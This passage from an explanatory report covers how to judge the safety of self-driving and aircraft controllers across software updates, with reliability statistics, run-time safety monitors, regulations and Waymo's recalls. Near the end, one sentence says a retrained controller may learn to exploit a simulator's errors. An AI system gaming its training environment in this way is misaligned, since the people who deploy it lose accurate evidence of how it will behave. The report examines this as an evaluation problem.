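The same problem affects reliability-growth curves, which plot the failure rate as developers find and fix faults, then project the trend forward. The simplest versions assume that every fix removes a fault and adds none. Suppose each fix removes a fault that causes one failure per 10 million km, but one fix in ten also adds a fault that causes one failure per million km. On average, the fixes leave the failure rate unchanged. A team that has made nine fixes in a row without adding a fault would see a falling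 curve and might expect it to keep falling.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Reliability is even harder to predict for learned controllers. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure probability rise and fall with no clear downward trend.

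### Ten updates that are each probably harmless

Regulators in several industries already accept some form of the argument that a new system is no worse than the old one. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before, and American rules let a new medical device through a simplified process if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what an assessor can conclude from such an argument when only fairly sure that the new system is no worse.

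Their analysis starts from two beliefs about the probability that a system fails when it has to act. The assessor has confidence 1 − α that the old system's failure probability is no higher than some limit p, and confidence c that the new system's is no higher than the old one's. If both beliefs are true, the new system meets the limit too. The chance that both are true is at least

c − α

If the assessor is 95% confident in each belief (α = 0.05 and c = 0.95), they can be at least 90% confident in the new system. There is a 5% chance that the old system was worse than claimed and a 5% chance that the update did harm. In the worst case, these never happen together, so the chance of one or the other is 10%.

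Each further update lowers the guaranteed confidence by 1 − c, so after k updates it is 1 − α − k(1 − c), as long as this is above zero.

| Updates since the last real evidence | Worst case, 95% sure of each update | If the doubts are independent, 95% sure of each | Worst case, 99% sure of each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 5 | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 10 | 45% | 57% | 85% |
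| 19 | 0% | 36% | 76% |

After ten updates, each 95% certain to be harmless, the original evidence guarantees only 45% confidence that the controller still meets the limit. The controller may have improved every time, but the stated beliefs can't justify more than 45%. Assuming that the doubts are independent raises the figure a little, but that assumption is weak when a team uses the same test suite for every update, because it will tend to miss the same kinds of harm.

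Confidence of 90% may sound high enough, but the other 10% can dominate the risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new, properly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the bad models. Littlewood and colleagues' worst case is harsher, because it allows a system that breaks its limit to fail every time. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 and 95% confidence in both beliefs, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 10%.

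### Evidence that slows the loss

The simplest remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that has a real record, rather than with the version just before it. If the team can be 95% confident that version 10 is no worse than version 0, the guaranteed figure is 90%, however many versions came between them. This comparison is harder because ten small changes may add up to a large one, but it catches a slow decline that ten separate comparisons could miss.

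Another remedy is better evidence that the update did no harm. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of change:

- For an ordinary bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously assume a 50% chance that the new version is no worse, because programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. With α at 5%, that would cut the guaranteed confidence to 45% after a single update. A developer with records of how often similar fixes did damage could justify a higher figure.
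- Replacing a part with a more reliable one usually helps, but the new part may meet its own specification and still not do what the rest of the system needs.
- Adding an independent safety check to an unchanged controller gives one of the strongest cases. As Salako and colleagues point out, the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Some doubt remains even here, because the check itself might cause an accident, for example by braking for no reason.

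A retrained controller is not much like any of these. Its developers may know that they added training scenes with roadworks, but not which of its other behaviors changed.

The most direct remedy is to test the new version itself. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The table shows the worst-case expected failure probability after the new system is tested without failures.

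| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Ten clean tests remove most of the extra risk, because they make it very unlikely that the new system fails most of the time. Many more tests bring the worst-case figure down to 0.1%, the limit claimed for the old system, but no lower. The assessor never said how likely the old system was to be much better than its limit, so the worst case always assumes that it was not. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% from the new system's record alone, and the team no longer needs the old system's record.

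Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting with the old system's estimated range of failure probabilities and updating it with the new system's test results is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. If the old system might have failed one time in ten, a few dozen tests would have exposed it. If the update cuts that rate to one in 10,000, the new system can pass thousands of tests and still be too dangerous to use. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure is 2.6 in 100,000, but updating the old system's range gives only 0.9 in 100,000.

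### What an old record is worth

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence gathered before a change counts after it. In their example, the car's software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because summer has fewer dangerous combinations of rain, darkness and traffic.

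After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. The winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would, or roughly one for every eight, and the benefit levels off as more are added. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Scenarios run before a controller was retrained would probably count for less, because engineers can measure how much less it rains in summer but have no equally simple measure of what retraining changed.

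Adding clean miles to the old version's record can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new version. Salako and colleagues consider a car that should cause no more than one death per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% confident that both the old and new versions are a hundred times better than that, and 95% confident that the new one is no worse than the old. The guaranteed confidence in the new version rises with the old version's clean miles until about 460 to 530 million, depending on the exact assumptions, and then falls.

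This happens because the assessor's beliefs don't specify how the chance of harm from the update depends on the old version's reliability. The entire 5% chance of harm could fall in the case where the old version was almost perfect, and a very long clean record makes that case more probable. To remove the effect, the team needs evidence that the update would be harmless even if the old version was extremely good.

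### Fixed scenarios and silent running

Developers can run every new version through a fixed set of simulated scenarios before it drives on a road. The set usually includes ordinary driving, known hazards and every real failure so far. If the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 50, the total has halved. But those 50 might include 30 scenarios that the old version passed, so the team should review those 30 individually instead of only comparing the totals.

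Fixed scenarios are good at showing that an old fault has come back. They cannot give a failure rate for real traffic, because developers chose them rather than sampling them from real traffic. Like a reserved simulator, they also become less useful as tests once developers use the results to train or adjust the controller.

In silent running, the old version drives the car while the new version receives live sensor data. The car records what the new version would do but doesn't carry it out. The new version is therefore tested with real weather, sensors and people at no extra risk. This is especially useful for testing perception. If the new version fails to notice a cyclist whom the car then passes, the recording shows the mistake even though the old version was driving.

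Judging the new version's driving decisions is harder. If the old version waited at a junction where the new one would have gone, the recording shows only what happened after waiting, so the team has to estimate what would have happened after going. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same problem for safety systems that intervene. If a system brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Researchers have dealt with this by reconstructing the path the car would have taken and modelling how other road users might have responded, which again relies on a simulator.

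Silent running can therefore show how often two versions disagree and in which situations, but it cannot measure the new version's crash rate, because the new version's decisions don't affect what happens on the road. For example, a new version that would follow the car in front too closely never ends up in that position during the test.

### Releasing a new version in stages

A staged release lets the new version drive a few cars first, then more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculated how quickly the numbers can grow. Let P be the confidence, before any operation, that the version has no dangerous fault at all, and let k be the length of the next stage as a multiple of all operation so far. After a record without a single mishap, the worst-case chance of at least one mishap in the next stage is the highest value of

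(1 − P) u (1 − uᵏ) / (P + (1 − P) u)

where u is the chance that a faulty version would have got through the operation so far, and can be anything from 0 to 1. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the highest value is 4.8%, at a u of about 0.7. A terrible version would almost certainly have failed already and a nearly perfect one will probably not fail soon, so the worst case lies between them.

At these values, each car-month of clean operation supports another five with at least 95% confidence. A larger fleet uses up those car-months faster. If 100 cars run a new version for a month without a mishap, the team can run it for another 500 car-months, which is two weeks for a fleet of 1,000 or a day and a half for a fleet of 10,000. If the team expands to 1,000 cars and those two weeks are also clean, the total record is 600 car-months, and the next stage can last 3,000 car-months. A fleet of 10,000 could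 then run for nine days before the team needs to check again.

A small first stage can reveal a large regression but will probably miss a small one. If each of the 100 cars drives 10,000 km in the month, together they drive a million km. An update that causes a crash every 100,000 km on average would almost certainly cause at least one in that distance. An update that causes one every 10 million km has only a 10% chance of doing so, but it would cause about ten crashes a month in a fleet of 10,000 cars.

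The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, so after an update in the middle of the release, the team must restart the record unless it can show that the update did no harm. One mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. A team could plausibly be 92% confident that a simple machine in a factory or a mine has no dangerous faults, but not that a large neural network in city traffic has none. For road cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is very low rather than zero, but this works only for a short, early period of operation.

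### An independent safety monitor

A run-time safety monitor is a separate program that checks what the controller is about to do and can overrule it. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement in which the main controller proposes a movement, a checker allows or rejects it, and a fallback controller brings the car to a safe state if the checker rejects it. The checker can be much simpler than the main controller. For example, it might measure the distance to a fixed obstacle with a laser scanner and brake if the car is approaching too fast.

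A monitor remains useful across updates because engineers can retrain the controller without changing it. If they can prove that the monitor always stops the car before a fixed obstacle, the proof still applies to the next controller, as long as the brakes, sensors and monitor stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places. In traffic, simple rules can't recognise too many of the dangers, and braking for every possible danger would stop the car too often for it to make much progress.

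For those dangers, a monitor's success rate with one controller does not carry over to a new one. Suppose version A makes 10 dangerous moves per million km and the monitor stops 90% of them, which leaves one. Version B makes only two, but the monitor seldom detects moves of that kind and stops 40% of them, which leaves 1.2. The car is now slightly less safe, even though its controller makes a fifth as many dangerous moves. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues say that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. The team has to measure the two together again after each update.

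Rechecking a system after an update requires more detailed records than a list of crashes. A monitor can miss a danger or intervene when there is none, and an update may make one of these failures more common while reducing the other. Salako and Muhammad found that if the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. They describe logging each decision with its inputs, the driving conditions and the software version. Without the version number, a team cannot tell which evidence an update has made out of date.

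### Fighter aircraft that change between flights

In military test programmes, each software version may get little flight time. The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test learned controllers, with safety pilots on board. The Aviationist (2026) reports that two research programmes flew their controllers in it against simulated opponents over 12 flights in December 2022. The aircraft then flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

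An average of almost 5,000 lines of code changed per flight. If all 21 flights had used the same software and none had failed, they would have ruled out failure rates above about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence. If the software changed in ways that mattered before every flight, each version flew only once, and one flight without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the same confidence level. The line count is also a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because retraining a network can alter every decision it makes without changing a line of code.

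Kohler dates the dogfights to 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* dates them to 2024, the year of the announcement. The magazine also reports that people on board locked onto the targets while the learned controller flew the aircraft, so the flights tested manoeuvring, not the whole task of air combat.

In 2025 Centaur, an air-combat controller built by the German defence company Helsing, made three test flights in a crewed Gripen E fighter. Helsing claims that Centaur can gain decades of experience in hours of simulated practice. Press accounts differ on what the flights involved. Even if all three were independent trials of one version, without failures, they would rule out only failure rates above 63%, however much simulated experience Centaur had.

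In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own controller had flown the X-62A during Have Remy, a project that tested missile evasion. The company says that it trained the controller on billions of simulated missions, that student test pilots flew it through more than 100 test points, and that engineers developed and tested updates within hours before sending them to the aircraft. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the project repeated the cycle of training and flying or went through it only once. If the controller changed between test points, the results cannot be treated as more than 100 trials of the same controller.

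Lockheed also says that the students gave feedback on monitoring programs that check whether the controller performs in flight as it did in simulation. Such a check could be useful after an update because a short flight would be enough to reveal a large difference. It could not detect dangerous behavior that occurs in both simulation and flight.

In another series, which ended in April 2026, the X-62A's controller used live infrared data to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet, and itself locked onto the target. Lockheed reports 27 completed intercepts in eight flights, after three months spent installing the controller and testing it on the ground. The published figure counts completed intercepts, not attempts. If there were only 27 attempts, all independent and made by one version of the controller, the results would rule out failure rates above about 10%. The Air Force also used the aircraft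 to test what it calls enhanced safety rules with a different company's controller, but has published few details.

Safety pilots, who can switch off the learned controller independently, remained the safeguard through all the X-62A's updates. According to Kohler, they never had to do so during the dogfights. Like any monitor, though, they can prevent only the failures they notice in time. The team increased the risk in steps, starting with defensive manoeuvres before flying the aircraft nose to nose. The two aircraft eventually came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in 1.1 seconds.

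## Deciding whether simulated evidence is enough to approve a fleet

Before a company removes the safety driver who could switch off a bad controller, someone has to decide that the robotaxi is safe enough to run alone, and much of the evidence will come from a simulator. Developers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for every step. British defence rules have long required safety cases, and UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover.

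A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check. Suppose a company claims that its cars will cause at most one injury crash per million km on the streets of one city. That claim might depend on four others:

- The company has found the situations in which the car could cause a crash.
- The controller handles those situations reliably.
- When a sensor or a brake fails, the car stops safely.
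- The company will notice new problems on the road and act on them.

Simulation mostly supports the second claim, and only if simulated results predict real ones. Developers can easily leave that condition unstated, so a reviewer should insist that they state it as a separate claim with its own evidence.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A developer whose controller has driven billions of simulated kilometres may be tempted to make the same assumption.

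### What a reviewer should ask for

| Item | What the developer should supply | Reason to send the case back |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A list of the events that count as failures, fixed before testing and used both in the simulator and on the road | The list covers collisions but not dangerous or illegal driving that happened to end well |
| Operating conditions | The roads, speeds, weather and hours the approval would cover, with the simulated and real distance in each | The car has met heavy rain only in the simulator |
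| Software version | The exact version tested and every change since | Most of the real distance belongs to older versions, and nobody has argued that it still counts |
| Validation results | Paired trials with this controller, including those in which the simulator was wrong | The only evidence is that the simulated images look realistic |
| Real exposure | Distance driven in each set of conditions, and the highest failure rate it leaves plausible | The case adds simulated and real distance together |
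| Unresolved failures | Every known failure without a proven fix, and what protects the public in the meantime | The list is empty after a long test programme |

The distance driven on real roads should also limit the size of the fleet. Suppose the company's simulator predicts one injury crash per 50 million km, and the cars have driven 3 million km on real roads without one. By the rule of three, the real rate could still be as high as one per million km. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would have an injury crash every 250 days if the simulator is right, but every five days at the upper limit. A fleet of 20 cars would have one every 250 days even at the upper limit. The reviewer could therefore approve 20 cars on this evidence and let the fleet grow in stages as the real-road record grows.

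### What the rules require

The European Union has a detailed rule on simulated evidence. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer may use simulation to support its case, but the simulator has to pass a credibility assessment, which covers five properties:

- what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it
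- how closely it reproduces real measurements
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- whether the people who use it have the training and procedures they need
- whether it suits this driving system and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate

The assessment covers the simulator as well as the car. The manufacturer documents the simulator's versions and where its data came from, checks the code for bugs and numerical errors, finds out which settings affect the results most, and compares simulated results with physical tests.

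The same regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Showing this with 95% confidence from road driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. As adopted, the regulation covered small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 cars of each type per year. If 1,500 cars each drove 12 hours a day, they would need over four and a half years to reach that total. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so simulation and engineering arguments have to support most of the claim.

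United Nations rules, which many countries apply through a 1958 agreement, take a similar approach. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since 2021. It accepts simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road, if the manufacturer shows what the simulator is valid for and how its results compare with physical tests. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, built around a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The parent body scheduled its vote for June, and the regulation would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

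The United States has no federal approval step for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags but set no minimum driving skill for software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme that would have included independent assessments.

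States decide who may operate on their roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for cars or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and the company must also submit a structured safety case. The department can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it drives.

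The mileage requirement is a very weak test by itself. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a driver has a 91% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and a controller that crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance. The California rules therefore depend heavily on the safety case and on what the department can find out about it.

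| Rules | Who checks the simulator | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority and the technical service that tests for it, before approval | The simulator's documentation and validation results, plus their own track and road tests for comparison |
| US federal | Nobody before deployment; NHTSA may ask afterwards | Crash reports, recall reports and the company's answers to formal questions |
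| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, through its review of the safety case | The safety case, test mileage, collisions, system failures and hard braking |

Under all of these rules, the developer builds the simulator, runs it and chooses most of the scenarios. A European assessor can ask for track tests and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. This small set of paired trials can expose a badly modelled brake, but it would probably miss a fault that appears once in a million miles.

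In California, the Public Utilities Commission decides who may charge passengers for driverless rides, separately from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The commission approved a filing from Waymo on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Less than three months later, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

### Waymo's world model

Alphabet's Waymo has the largest public record of any driverless fleet. By November 2026 it had about 4,500 vehicles and offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reported in February that the company had driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

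Waymo (2026) described simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to safety and introduced a learned world model adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo's model generates camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured by laser). According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo started from a general model because a simulator trained only on a company's own recordings reflects only what its cars have encountered, whereas Genie 3 had learned from a large and varied collection of video. The simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, snow on a tropical road and a flooded residential area.

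Waymo demonstrated the model with generated scenes but published no benchmark of how well those scenes predict what its cars do in reality. Tests of robot world models have shown that realistic video is poor evidence of predictive accuracy. For a flooded road, the simulator has to reproduce how the water looks to the cameras and lidar, which determines whether the car detects it. It also has to predict what happens when the car drives in, which depends on the water's depth, the current and the tyres' grip. A model can generate convincing water and still wrongly predict when a car would lose control in it.

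### The flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and slowed, but drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which gives Waymo's own account, covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. It describes the defect as slowing for such water on higher-speed roads but not stopping.

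The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

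Waymo had shown the world model generating a flood, but it has not said whether it used such scenes to test the software its cars were running in April, so the incident does not show that the world model failed. The generated scene was also residential, while the recall concerns faster roads. The car's sensors worked in the April incident, so better images of water would not have prevented it. A useful simulation would have had to penalise the decision to continue. A reviewer needs the list of tested conditions to give the road's speed, the water's depth and what the car should do, because "flooding" alone is too broad.

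### Construction zones and a fix that did not last

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving and lists 13 events in which cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

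Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The update changed the software's priorities, improved its recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them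 from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

Waymo then halted driverless freeway rides across the country and, on 19 November, filed two more recalls. Rivers reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed lanes and had no final remedy by the end of the month. The other concerns police hand signals at junctions, and Waymo had completed the software update for it on 6 November.

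Most of these failures came in groups, with five cars on one day, seven on another and three on each of two more. Every car runs the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others. This weakens calculations that treat each mile as an independent trial, because a fleet can drive for months without a failure and then have seven in a day. Reviewers should therefore consider how many different closures the cars have met, and in how many cities, as well as how many miles they have driven.

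### The school buses

The school-bus recall involved a regression. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which is again Waymo's own account, this feature did not make cars drive past stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on.

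The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. The first known event was on 22 September, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, with no collisions. NHTSA (2025) reported that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of producing a citation. The true number of violations was probably higher, because a citation requires a witness or a camera.

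A fixed simulated scenario could have caught this fault before release, but only if it contained whatever made the car treat itself as an obstruction. Both versions might have passed a test with a stopped bus on an empty street. The recall report does not describe the simulations Waymo ran.

Waymo installed a fix for illegal school bus passing between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and refused to suspend service around Texas schools. Austin's school district had by then counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the fix yet, but that cannot explain the later violations, which brought the count to 24 by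 mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, reconstructed the violation of 12 January in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to the report, the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

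In this case, the controller stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. A simulator that tests the driving software with a remote assistant who never makes mistakes would record a success. The safety case has to cover the whole service, including how often assistants make mistakes and whether the car should act on an answer that contradicts what its cameras show.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix was supposed to be complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The safety researcher Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed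 the problem.

### The crash comparison with human drivers

Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's latest claims of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, explains the method in more detail. It covers driving without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They limited the human figures to similar vehicles and roads, gave more weight to the parts of each city where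 Waymo drives most, and corrected for unreported injury crashes.

In a study of Waymo's vehicles, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% lower than the human rate, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because Waymo had about two such crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 13. More miles narrow the interval. If a fleet had two serious crashes where the human rate predicted 40, the reduction would be 95%, with an interval from about 82% to 99%.

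All the paper's authors worked for Waymo, which is a reason to check their choices, though the underlying crash reports are public. Independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found that the cars are safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which avoids the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

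Choosing a human benchmark is harder. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so an autonomous car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober person in a new car. Waymo's cars also travel between passengers with nobody inside to injure. This probably accounts for part of the reduction in injury crashes, although it cannot explain fewer injuries to pedestrians.

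For an approval decision, the main limitation is that the comparison pools many software versions over several years. For example, the school-bus fault existed for about three months and caused no known collision, so it had no effect on the crash figures. The 56.7 million miles were driven on surface streets, so they provide no evidence about freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. They are also too few to compare death rates, since showing a human-level rate takes about 275 million miles without a death.

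A fleet's crash rate can fall while its total number of crashes rises. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. But its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. A reviewer who approves a larger fleet has to consider both the rate and the total.

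Companies can also use simulation to compare their cars with human drivers in a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The company said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model estimates what a person would do once the child appeared, so it does not show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby.

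### What the recalls are evidence of

The recalls show that a company with billions of simulated miles can still release software that fails in ordinary situations, such as roadworks, school buses and flooded roads. They also show that a fix can pass the developer's own validation without solving the whole problem. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated its school-bus update before installing it.

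The recall reports do not show that the simulator caused the failures. Waymo may have left a situation out of its simulated tests, simulated it inaccurately, or simulated it well and scored the wrong behaviour as acceptable. Each would need a different remedy, and the reports don't contain enough detail to show which happened. A reviewer with access to the test records could find out by running each real failure in the simulator. If the simulated car also enters the closed lane, the simulator was adequate and the problem was in the tests, but if the car stops, the simulator is missing something.

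The recalls also don't show that the fleet is less safe than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of illegal passes in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. That comparison is weak too, because people also drive far more miles there. The relevant figure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, so a regulator would need to count both violations and encounters. Autonomous cars can cause far fewer serious crashes than people and still be worse at obeying a closed-lane sign. An approval can reflect both facts, as California's did when it banned Waymo from freeways but allowed it on other streets.

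### Proof or preparation

The best argument for treating simulation as proof is that often nothing better exists for the most dangerous situations. Nobody can ethically test a car by sending real children into its path, and measuring a very low death rate on the road takes longer than a software version stays in use. A regulator who refuses simulated evidence therefore has to approve cars on less evidence, or keep them off the road even if they would save lives. Aviation already relies on simulators in a similar way. Experienced airline pilots can train for a new aircraft type entirely in a flight simulator, provided the authorities have qualified that simulator against data from the real aircraft.

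The best argument for treating simulation only as preparation is that developers need a simulator most for conditions where they have no real data to validate it. Ten thousand accurate predictions of ordinary braking are weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate about a flooded road at night. The comparison with pilots who train in simulators is also weak, because instructors have watched generations of pilots move from the simulator to the aircraft. A retrained controller has no such history, and it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

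The disagreement is partly about which claim the simulation has to support. Simulation can reasonably count as proof of a narrow claim, such as that the car avoids a crash in 99% of cut-ins at given speeds and distances, if track tests confirm a sample of the results. It cannot prove the fleet's total failure rate, because that includes failures in situations nobody thought to simulate. In the earlier example, the simulator gave one injury crash per 50 million km, while the road record was consistent with a rate as high as one per million km. If the simulator is exactly right about the situations it covers, they account for 0.02 crashes per million km, and the situations it leaves out could account for up to 0.98 more. More simulated driving would not reduce that figure.

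A reviewer should also treat simulated failures and successes differently. If the car enters a closed lane in the simulator and again on a test track, that is enough to withhold approval for roads where lanes might be closed. Even if the car handles every simulated closure correctly, the reviewer needs to check how many real closures it has encountered.

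## Applying the same checks to software agents

A software agent is a language model that does tasks on a computer, such as rebooking a flight or fixing a bug. It types commands, clicks links and calls tools, which are functions that look up or change information. Developers now train these agents much as Gigaflow trained its drivers, by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the environment where they will work. As with Gigaflow, developers need to find out whether success in the simulation predicts success in real use.

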